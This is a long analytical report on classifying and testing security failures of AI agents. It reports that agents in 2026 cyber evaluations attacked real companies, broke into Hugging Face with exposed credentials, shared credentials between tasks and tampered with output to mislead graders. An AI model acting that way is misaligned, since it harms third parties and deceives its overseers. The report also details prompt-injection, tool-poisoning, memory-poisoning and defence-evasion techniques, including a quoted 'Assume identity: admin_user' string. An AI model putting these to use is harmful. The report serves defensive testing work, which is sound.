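OWASP's examples support the choice of LLM01. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, quotes one in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or similar channel. The user's LLM then acts on the text, using the user's access to do things the attacker could not do directly. The stranger's email works the same way, through an inbox.

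The labels differ because people use them for different jobs. A tester who reads the NIST label knows to put hidden instructions in emails and watch for data leaks. The ATLAS label helps the staff who monitor the company's network decide what to look for. Developers need the CWE numbers, and managers can use the OWASP entries to compare this problem with others. A report can therefore call the attack an indirect prompt injection and the flaw an unnecessary permission without contradiction.

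Assessors using the same catalogue can have real disagreements. One might choose CWE-250 because the assistant has permission to send mail but only needs to read it. Another might choose CWE-862 because staff use the assistant to send replies, so it needs the permission, but the software never checks whether anyone authorised this particular message. They can settle the question by finding out what the company needs the assistant to do. The company would remove the sending function in the first case and add an approval step in the second.

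Listing the weaknesses separately also helps. If the report lists only CWE-1427, the developers may close the finding once a new system prompt stops the assessors' test email, and leave the sending permission unchanged.

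## Weaknesses of AI agents

Because the mail assistant can send email, an attacker who manipulates it can cause a harmful action, not just a bad answer. With a chatbot that only writes text, a person still reads the answer and decides what to do. When the assistant follows the stranger's hidden paragraph, the company's own software finds the file and sends it from the employee's account. The document store and the mail server receive what look like ordinary requests from the employee.

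T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, separate the weaknesses that applications inherit from their LLM, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, from those that appear only when developers add memory, other agents or tools. An attack in which a stranger's email makes an assistant send out a file relies on both kinds, because prompt injection manipulates the model's output and a tool sends the file. T Y and Nath also argue that existing LLM safeguards assume human supervision, single exchanges, trusted input and text-only output. An assistant that reads strangers' email and sends messages breaks at least the last two assumptions.

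### The confused deputy

The mail attack follows the confused deputy pattern, named after *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper that OWASP cites in its draft guidance on agents. In the classic case, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) on a shared computer had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records asked the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

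Like the compiler, the mail assistant has authority the stranger lacks. The stranger supplies only text, but the software checks the assistant's permissions instead of the stranger's, so the stranger doesn't need to steal a password.

But the compiler was easier to fix than an agent, because it received the file name in a known place and its programmers could add a check on whether the user was allowed to write to that file. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) points out that with agents, the confusion comes from natural language instead of system calls. Any sentence in an email might redirect the agent, so there is no single value to check.

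A common remedy for confused deputies is to make the deputy act with the requester's permissions, but this also works less well for AI agents. It helps when an agent without access to personnel records asks a more privileged agent to fetch them, a case that OWASP lists. It does not protect the mail assistant, because the software treats the employee as the requester, and the employee is allowed to both read the merger file and send email. The company would have to tie permissions to the origin of each piece of text, which is difficult once the model has combined all the text in one context window.

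The comparison does not apply when nobody is trying to confuse the agent. An agent can misuse its authority because it misunderstood an instruction or pursued its task too far.

### OWASP's two lists of agent risks

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. A separate OWASP project is drafting AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. Version 0.8 of the AIVSS document starts by describing ten "core risks", and according to that document, the Top 10 is largely based on them. The last column below gives the main core risk that OWASP matches to each Top 10 entry, with its AIVSS number.

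| Entry | What happens | Main AIVSS core risk |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's task | 10. Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | 1. Agentic AI Tool Misuse |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | An agent acts with access beyond its intended scope | 2. Agent Access Control Violation |
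| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is malicious | 8. Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Text leads an agent to run an attacker's code | 1. Agentic AI Tool Misuse |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted notes change later behaviour | 6. Agent Memory and Context Manipulation |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | 4. Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation |
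| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through connected systems | 3. Agent Cascading Failures |
| ASI09 Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | 5. Agent Identity Impersonation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts on its own against its owner's wishes | 2. Agent Access Control Violation |

Two core risks are not the main match for any entry in the Top 10. Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction (number 7) concerns agents that control things like power grids, factories or live servers. Agent Untraceability (number 9) is the lack of a usable record of what an agent did. A team that works only from the Top 10 could easily overlook its logs.

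The categories overlap, so two assessors could put the same finding in different classes. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) uses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate ASI01. That entry corresponds to core risk 10 in the AIVSS document, which instead uses EchoLeak to illustrate core risk 2. Both choices are reasonable because the attack changed what the agent was doing and also crossed an access boundary.

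The order of the core risks is also a poor guide to priorities. OWASP says the risks are listed from most to least severe, as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and goal manipulation last. But in a December 2025 survey of contributors, access control came first, closely followed by critical systems and goal manipulation. Cascading failures, third in the document, ranked near the bottom. The average scores differed by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but disagreement among contributors could also have produced it, because high and low scores for the same risk would average out.

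The evidence for the ten entries is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the entries "are not theoretical risks", and their announcement names an incident for six of them. The four without one include ASI07 and ASI08, the two entries that concern failures among several agents.

### Tools and their descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, gives outsiders several ways to reach an agent. Developers offer tools through MCP servers. When the mail assistant connects to one, the server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of accepted inputs. The assistant's software copies this into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. When the model outputs a request, the software passes it to the server and copies the result back into the context window. The server can therefore add text to the model's context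 window both before and after a tool runs.

Suppose the company adds a free currency converter. Its description includes an instruction for the model to find the latest contract before each conversion and copy it into an input called "reference". The employee sees only the tool's name. If the model follows the instruction, the contract goes to the converter's owner as part of a normal request. OWASP describes the same trick for stealing the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. The converter's code may work perfectly, so a scan for malicious code would find nothing.

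The attack may work even if the employee never uses the converter. Descriptions from every connected server share one context window, so the converter's description could contain an instruction to add a hidden recipient whenever the model uses the company's trusted mail tool. Microsoft calls this cross-server instruction override.

MCP software also has ordinary security flaws. According to Microsoft, organisations published 99 CVE records for it in 2025. OWASP mentions research that found many servers accepting connections from anyone on the same local network. A conventional scanner can find such a server, but it can't detect a misleading sentence in a tool's description.

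An agent can do damage with legitimate tools even without any malicious text. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent misinterprets an instruction to clear a cache of temporary files as one to delete a computer's main directory. The agent has permission to do this, so a permission check would not stop it.

Requiring human approval would help, but it can fail too. In a year of tests on deployed agents, Microsoft's red team exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other kind. The testers sent so many requests that people stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. An approval message can also be too vague. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi et al.) gives the example of an agent that asks whether it may send an email but omits the recipient and the contents. Microsoft recommends generating the message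 from the tool request itself, since an attacker may have influenced the agent's description of it.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

Bryan and colleagues, who work with Microsoft's AI red team, tested memory poisoning on an experimental mail assistant. The assistant could reply to each incoming email, ignore it or notify the user, and it chose what to save in its long-term memory. The researchers sent it a poisoned email, followed by 30 ordinary ones, ten for each action. The ten that needed a reply were all about the company's code.

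The poisoned email looked like a colleague's question about documentation, but it contained an instruction for the assistant to remember to forward its future replies about code to an outside address. The attack worked on four of the ten relevant emails. For the other six, the assistant replied without consulting its memory.

The researchers then changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory before replying, which would make an assistant whose memory hadn't been poisoned more helpful. The attack's success rate rose above 80%. The increase makes sense because the first version had failed only when the assistant ignored its memory. The percentages are rough, since the test used one model, GPT-4o, and only ten relevant emails.

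An employee might not notice anything wrong, because the assistant handled unrelated mail normally. When the poisoned email only asked it to forward messages, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, but asking it to forward them "quietly" made the theft much harder to spot.

Deleting the poisoned email does not delete the saved note. An assessor should therefore plant a note in one session and look for its effects in another. If several people share an agent's memory, one person's note may affect someone else. OWASP also describes attackers building up a harmful rule over several sessions from fragments that each look harmless. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside authorisation for every change to memory and checking that a note is relevant before the agent acts on it.

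### Inherited identities and credentials

Agents often work with the access rights of someone other than the person using them. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a developer builds an agent that writes reports and lets it use the developer's own permissions. Any colleague who asks the agent for a report can then see confidential financial records, without manipulating the model. The mistake was to give the agent the developer's access instead of the user's.

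A credential that gives an agent too much access can let an attacker steal private data. One such attack uses the MCP connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The attacker posts a task with hidden instructions in a public project. When a developer asks an agent to look through the open tasks, the agent reads the instructions, fetches data from the developer's private projects and copies it into a public proposal for a code change. A credential limited to the public project would prevent the theft even if the model followed the instructions.

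Access rights may also last too long. OWASP describes an agent that keeps an administrator's role for 30 minutes after finishing a task, and an attacker can use that access to delete data during that time. When agents share an account, an attacker who compromises one of them gains the access of all of them. Some systems let an agent claim a role in plain text, so an attacker can write "Assume identity: admin_user" and receive an administrator's access.

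### Components that change after approval

An agent's supply chain includes text as well as code. Microsoft notes that a compromised component can change an agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions, without altering any program file. For example, the description of a currency converter tool might be harmless when a company reviews it and malicious a week later. Microsoft therefore recommends pinning the version of each tool description and monitoring it for changes, as developers do with code.

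OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, became popular before it was secure. A security audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons, including some that posed as trading bots and stole login details.

A trusted supplier can create a similar problem by adding an agent to a product that the company approved years ago. The agent inherits the product's permissions, and because it arrives as an ordinary update, it may not trigger a new review. Programming agents can also invent the name of a software package. If an attacker registers a package under that name, the agent may install it.

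### Failures that spread between agents

OWASP distinguishes supply-chain problems, which agents inherit from shared components, from cascading failures, which spread between agents while they work. In one scenario, an attacker takes over an agent that reports a warehouse's stock and makes it report a false shortage. A planning agent acts on the report and orders other warehouses to send their stock there, which causes real shortages elsewhere. The planning agent works as designed, and its own components may have no flaws.

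An honest mistake can spread in the same way. Suppose five agents work in sequence and each passes on a correct result 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects another's, the final result is correct about 77% of the time:

```
0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77
```

Adding another agent to check the work would help, but less than expected if it runs on the same model as the others and tends to make the same mistakes. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, similarly warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, because their errors can spread and reinforce one another.

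Attackers can also target the way agents coordinate. In one of OWASP's examples, they take over a customer service agent and use it to send fraudulent requests to a financial agent, which accepts any message from the customer service agent. To prevent this, the financial agent's software has to check whether a customer service agent is allowed to make that request. Encryption would not help, since the message does come from the customer service agent.

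### Missing logs

If the mail assistant sends the merger file from the employee's account, the mail server's log may show only that the employee sent a message, not that an agent wrote it or that a stranger's email prompted it. The document store keeps its own log, perhaps under a different account name. Without a shared identifier for the whole operation, an investigator may be unable to connect the entries in the two logs.

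Agents can also damage the logs needed to investigate an attack. OWASP describes a malicious MCP server that instructs an agent to "clean temporary debug logs", so that deleting evidence looks like maintenance. An attacker could instead add false entries to mislead investigators.

An assessor should report a missing log because, without one, the company may be unable to tell which notes in the assistant's memory are poisoned. A missing log still fits poorly with the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, since it doesn't let anyone into a system.

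### Two sets of incidents without an outside attacker

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

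Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was working in a copy of the internet and stopped when it found out otherwise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

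Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September, the company had concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. It calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

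Anthropic's experiments support the change of view. Researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence. Mythos 5 continued its attack when they made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but they would be less reliable with Mythos 5.

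Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts at concealment. It was assessing its own products, and it has engaged the independent evaluator METR to investigate. Misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

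In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test tasks. Agents working on separate tasks also exchanged messages and credentials through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software.

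OpenAI's report links this behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for reaching answers in unintended ways. Unlike the models in the incidents that Anthropic assessed, OpenAI's models sometimes tampered with their output to mislead automated graders.

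On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert. Staff used the logs to trace the activity to a test, but they didn't recognise how serious the activity was and decided that it did not need to stop.

Hugging Face treated the incident as an attack. The Record reports that the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and called the intruder "the attacker". OpenAI describes the same actions as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve their tasks.

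### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

The taxonomy that Bryan and colleagues published in April 2025 covers agent failures whether or not an attacker causes them. It draws on Microsoft's own tests of agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The taxonomy sorts 27 failure modes by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents.

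| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | Takeover of an existing agent; addition of a malicious agent; an agent posing as another; interference with the order in which agents work; tampering with how new agents are set up; jailbreaks that form across several agents | Harmful content in messages between agents; unequal treatment of users; organisational knowledge loss; prioritisation leading to user safety issues |
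| Known from other AI systems | Memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; indirect prompt injection; bypass of human approval; compromised or malicious functions; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance | Insufficient transparency and accountability; parasocial relationships; bias amplification; user impersonation; too little information for meaningful consent; hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions |

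A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the agent system. A safety failure typically harms users or society. Neither definition requires an attacker. In one example of excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee without asking. In an example of a prioritisation failure, an agent has to add entries to a full database and deletes all the existing ones to make room.

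In June 2026 Microsoft added seven more failure modes:

- compromise of an agent's supply chain
- goal hijacking
- agents that gain access by overstating their permissions to other agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example with text too small for a person to read
- contamination of a long session by misleading material near its start
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of an agent's internal design

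Microsoft describes all seven additions in terms of what an attacker could do. They make the taxonomy more useful for planning attacks on an agent, but add little about failures that don't involve an attacker.

### Classifying failures that have no attacker

The table applies the three sets of categories to the 2026 incidents. The placements are interpretations, because none of the frameworks classifies these incidents.

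| What went wrong | OWASP Top 10 | AIVSS core risks | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test environment gave access to outside systems | No clear entry | 8, as a gap in the execution environment | Insufficient isolation |
| Anthropic's instructions set no limits on targets | No clear entry | 7, as actions without proper restrictions | Excessive agency |
| A model pursued its task despite likely harm | ASI10 Rogue Agents | No single risk | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues |
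| Separate agents shared messages and credentials | ASI10, loosely | 3, as harmful collaboration | No close match |
| A model dismissed evidence that its target was real | No clear entry | No clear entry | Agent misalignment, an effect and not a failure mode |

A framework built around an adversary can describe much of what the agents did if assessors treat the agent as the attacker. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers the use of exposed credentials by a person or a program, and OpenAI compares its agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human intruders. CVE records can cover the vulnerabilities that the agents exploited in ordinary software.

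Such a description helps the organisation that suffered the break-in, but it leaves out why the agents attacked. A security team normally takes an attacker's motives as given and tries to block the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI can also change their models' behaviour by stating which targets are allowed, removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding unintended routes in training. A finding that lists only stolen credentials and a software flaw would not lead anyone to these remedies.

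AIVSS comes closer by treating a rogue agent as the result of combined failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement. Access control did fail, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Traceability and goal enforcement match the incidents less well. Both companies had records they could use to reconstruct events, and the models caused harm through the way they pursued the goals they had been given, not by abandoning those goals.

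Microsoft's categories fit the incidents best, with a plausible place for most of their main features. But Microsoft's definition of a security failure refers to the agent system itself, so the theft of Hugging Face's data, a loss of confidentiality for Hugging Face, is mainly a safety failure of OpenAI's agents. In a company with separate safety and security teams, each could reasonably assume that the other handles such cases. The taxonomy also has no good category for agents that start cooperating without instructions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) puts agent interaction failures in their own category, separate from governance failures.

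The incidents do not show how often an office assistant would behave this way, because the models were running without their usual safeguards on tasks that called for hacking. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task more than a hundredfold.

Assessors can test for the same behaviour without playing an attacker. Anthropic has added an exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. For the mail assistant, an assessor could ask for a summary of a document that the employee is not allowed to open. The assistant should report that it has no access. If it looks for another account or asks a more privileged agent to fetch the document, the assessor has found a problem that testing with hostile emails would not have revealed.

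## Testing how often an attack succeeds

Testers repeat an attack many times to measure its success rate, because one attempt can't show how often it works. A malicious email that fails against an AI mail assistant once might work on the next try. A single success proves that the attack is possible, but not whether it works nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

### What the rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published attack success rates give the share of goals that testers achieved, often after many attempts at each, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. If a tester tries 100 goals 50 times each, and at least one attempt works for 80 of them, the published rate may be 80% even if nearly all of the 5,000 attempts failed.

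A rate is meaningful only if the tester also reports five details:

| Detail | What the tester must state | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success | The merger file reaches an outside address |
| Judge | Who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded | A program that looks for the file in outgoing mail |
| Attempts | How many there were, and how the tester combined them | 300 emails, each counted separately |
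| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker can see and change | The attacker knows the product and can send email, but sees no logs |
| Version | The model, settings and safeguards under test | The same model version, system prompt, tools and mail filter that staff use |

The choice of goal can greatly change the measured success rate. A tester who counts every search for the merger file will get a higher rate than one who counts only files that leave the company. Recording both rates is useful because the difference shows how many attacks the safeguards outside the model stopped.

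### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Sending another email costs almost nothing, so a 1% success rate gives little protection unless someone notices the earlier attempts.

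A test with no successes does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10 clean tests, an assessor can rule out only rates above about 26%, by the exact formula. After 300, the assessor can rule out rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

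Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often wrong. Suppose a certain email never fools the AI assistants at half of all companies, but fools those at the other half 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, so the formulas would give 100 attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. For 100 attempts on one randomly chosen company, the actual chance is 43%, because the email never works at half of the companies.

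Results for real models show the same pattern. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, it would have been about 38% and 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, by which point independent attempts would have been practically certain to succeed. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Projecting from a single attempt would have exaggerated the danger, so testers should measure the success rate after different numbers of attempts.

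Dependence can also make a system look safer than it is. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same text, sending 300 copies of one email amounts to a single test. A real attacker may learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. If the assistant has memory, an early email may leave a note that helps a later one, so testers need to reset the memory between attempts or treat the series as one attempt.

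Counting attempts differently can make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 chances at each harmful request and in effect needed only one success, while the established method had a single chance. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

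The researchers then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, much of an elaborate jailbreak's apparent power may come from repeated attempts.

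### Starting from an attacker

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that AI testers should borrow threat modelling from cyber red teams, which imitate intruders on computer networks. A cyber red team typically chooses an adversary with a particular objective and level of access, then looks for any route to that objective. An AI test that starts from a list of hostile prompts may produce a precise success rate without making clear which attacker the prompts represent.

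An attack on the mail assistant would succeed at different rates for a stranger who can only send email, a supplier who can edit a shared document, and an employee who can question the assistant directly, so an average would not describe any of them. The threat model also helps the team remember to try routes that don't involve the AI model, such as a stolen password.

Chouldechova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through statistical reasoning. They recommend that testers write down a threat model with criteria for success, a defined range of attack goals and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without a threat model, nobody can tell what population the rate describes. They don't ask this of red teams that simply look for examples of unforeseen failures. Such teams should be free to explore, but they shouldn't report their results as a rate.

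### How a structured test runs

OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The OWASP guide contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. According to Hacker Noob Tips, each test has the same four steps: define an objective, carry out the test, interpret the response and recommend a remedy.

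An assessor of the mail assistant would probably start with AITG-APP-02, for indirect prompt injection, and AITG-APP-06, for the limits on an agent's behaviour. AITG-DAT-02 covers data theft while the system is running. The guide also has tests for bias, hallucination and explainability, which a security team may want to leave to others.

A separate OWASP project gives a more detailed procedure for prompt injection. Applied to the mail assistant, the main steps in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* are as follows:

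1. Collect known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, and check that they cover different strategies, such as invisible text and encoded instructions.
2. Tailor them to the system. A generic request for offensive language is less useful here than a hidden paragraph that asks for the merger file.
3. Pair each attack with a way of detecting success. To detect theft by email, it is usually better to watch for the outgoing message than to scan the model's answer.
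4. Send the attacks by the route that real ones would take, through the company's mail filter, with the same model version, tools and permissions as in daily use.
5. Vary the wording, encoding and formatting of attacks, since a filter may recognise only the original.
6. Run each test several times and report the rate.
7. Judge how much harm the successful attacks could do, decide whether the company can accept it, and repeat the tests regularly.

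The AI Exchange also recommends testing the tools without the model. The assessor can send the mail tool a request to forward a file to a stranger and check whether the software blocks it. If the only rule against this is a sentence in the system prompt, the tool will forward the file, and the assessor will have found the problem without measuring how often an attack succeeds. The test should also include ordinary emails, because a filter that blocks every attack is useless if it also blocks half the company's mail.

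Open-source scanners automate parts of this procedure. Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin* generates hostile text, places it where untrusted content enters the prompt, and inspects the model's output for signs that the text influenced it. This makes it easy to try many variants after every change to the system prompt. But an assistant can write a normal summary while its mail tool sends out the file, so checking only the answer could record a successful theft as a failed attack. For this system, the assessor should add a dummy file containing a unique phrase and search outgoing mail for that phrase.

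### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A scanner's attacks are mostly fixed in advance, but a real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers attacked each defence with at least one method that learns from failed attempts. In their search method, a language model proposes attack texts, a program scores how close each comes to the goal, and the model rewrites the best ones for the next round. Another method also trains the model that writes the attacks, using reinforcement learning. The researchers ran an online competition too, in which more than 500 people attacked a selection of the defences by hand.

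| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers distinguish trusted text from other text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Above 90% |
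| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | The software compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A team that ran only those tests would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

The successful attacks show why the defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so attackers presented the malicious action as a step needed to fulfil that request. MELON runs the model once normally and once with an instruction only to summarise the material. If both runs request the same action, such as sending an email, MELON treats the material as containing a hidden instruction. Attackers who knew this added a sentence telling the model to ignore the malicious instruction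 when it was only summarising, so the second run did not request the malicious action.

These rates are close to a worst case. The researchers assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power, and some attacks used a detector's confidence score as feedback. A stranger who emails one company gets much less feedback, but many mail assistants are commercial products that an attacker can buy and practise on. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks.

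The experiment tested defences that try to make the model resist or recognise an attack. It did not test a rule that limits what a successful attack can do by requiring an employee to approve each outgoing attachment.

Newer research distinguishes more carefully between attackers with different knowledge of the target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against pop-ups and web pages meant to mislead agents browsing the web. One attacker uses the same default pages against every defence. Another can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the pages based on its responses. A third reuses pages that worked on a different agent, without querying the target. The third attacker most resembles the stranger with a practice copy, so a test of the mail assistant could use the same design.

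### Benchmarks, automated search and people

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks, let testers compare models on the same attacks. They lose value once developers train on those attacks or attackers invent new ones. Automated search can find attacks that nobody has written down. Human red teams can learn how an organisation works and notice, for instance, that its staff approve anything marked "urgent payroll".

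Two studies that compared human and automated attacks got opposite results. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave each method the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Automated search found 47 confirmed flaws, a set of attack templates found 18, and human experts found 12. Nasr and colleagues compared their search method with human participants on a selection of their scenarios. The search method succeeded in 69% of these, and the human participants succeeded in all of them.

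The difference comes largely from what each study held equal. An equal number of queries suits a program, which can generate thousands of variants, while a person is limited mainly by time. In the competition, hundreds of people tried and only one had to succeed, the same advantage that repeated attempts gave the jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues also counted 47 distinct flaws across six categories, including models that deliberately underperform, so not all of the flaws are ways to steal a file.

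It makes sense to run a scanner on the mail assistant after every change and an adaptive search before each major release. Human testers cost more, so the company should use them where an attack would do the most damage. It should also tell them which defences are in place. Nasr and colleagues recommend this because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail once someone describes it online.

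### Results for models released in 2026

The makers of leading models publish some test results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. The published success rates have fallen sharply.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% of attacks succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser | 0% |
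| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 97.13% robustness |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of direct injection | 99.99% robustness |

The Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT-6 Sol figures come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

The browser test recorded zero successes in 129 scenarios, but the true rate could still be up to about 2.3% if each scenario counts as one independent test. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that another company's mail assistant lacks.

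In OpenAI's figures, indirect injections got through 2.87% of the time and direct ones 0.01%, a 287-fold difference. The mail assistant faces mainly indirect injections. If each email had a 2.87% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 emails.

Other tests still find successful attacks. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for them, just as model makers have a reason to publish good results. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may resist every attack placed in a web page and still fail halfway through a long task with unfamiliar tools. A company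 choosing a model for its mail assistant can use the published rates to draw up a shortlist, but it has to test the finished product itself.

### Judges that make mistakes

Testers can't read thousands of answers, so they often let another language model decide which attacks succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

```
measured rate = α × (share of real successes that the judge recognises)
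              + (1 − α) × (share of failures that the judge calls successes)
```

When an attack rarely succeeds, even a judge with a low false-positive rate can record more false successes than real ones. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 3% of failures. The measured success rate will be about 3.9%, and roughly three-quarters of the recorded successes will be false.

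Comparing systems doesn't cancel out a judge's errors, because those errors can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models against which attacks succeed exactly half the time. A judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. An earlier study found such a difference in practice. Judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

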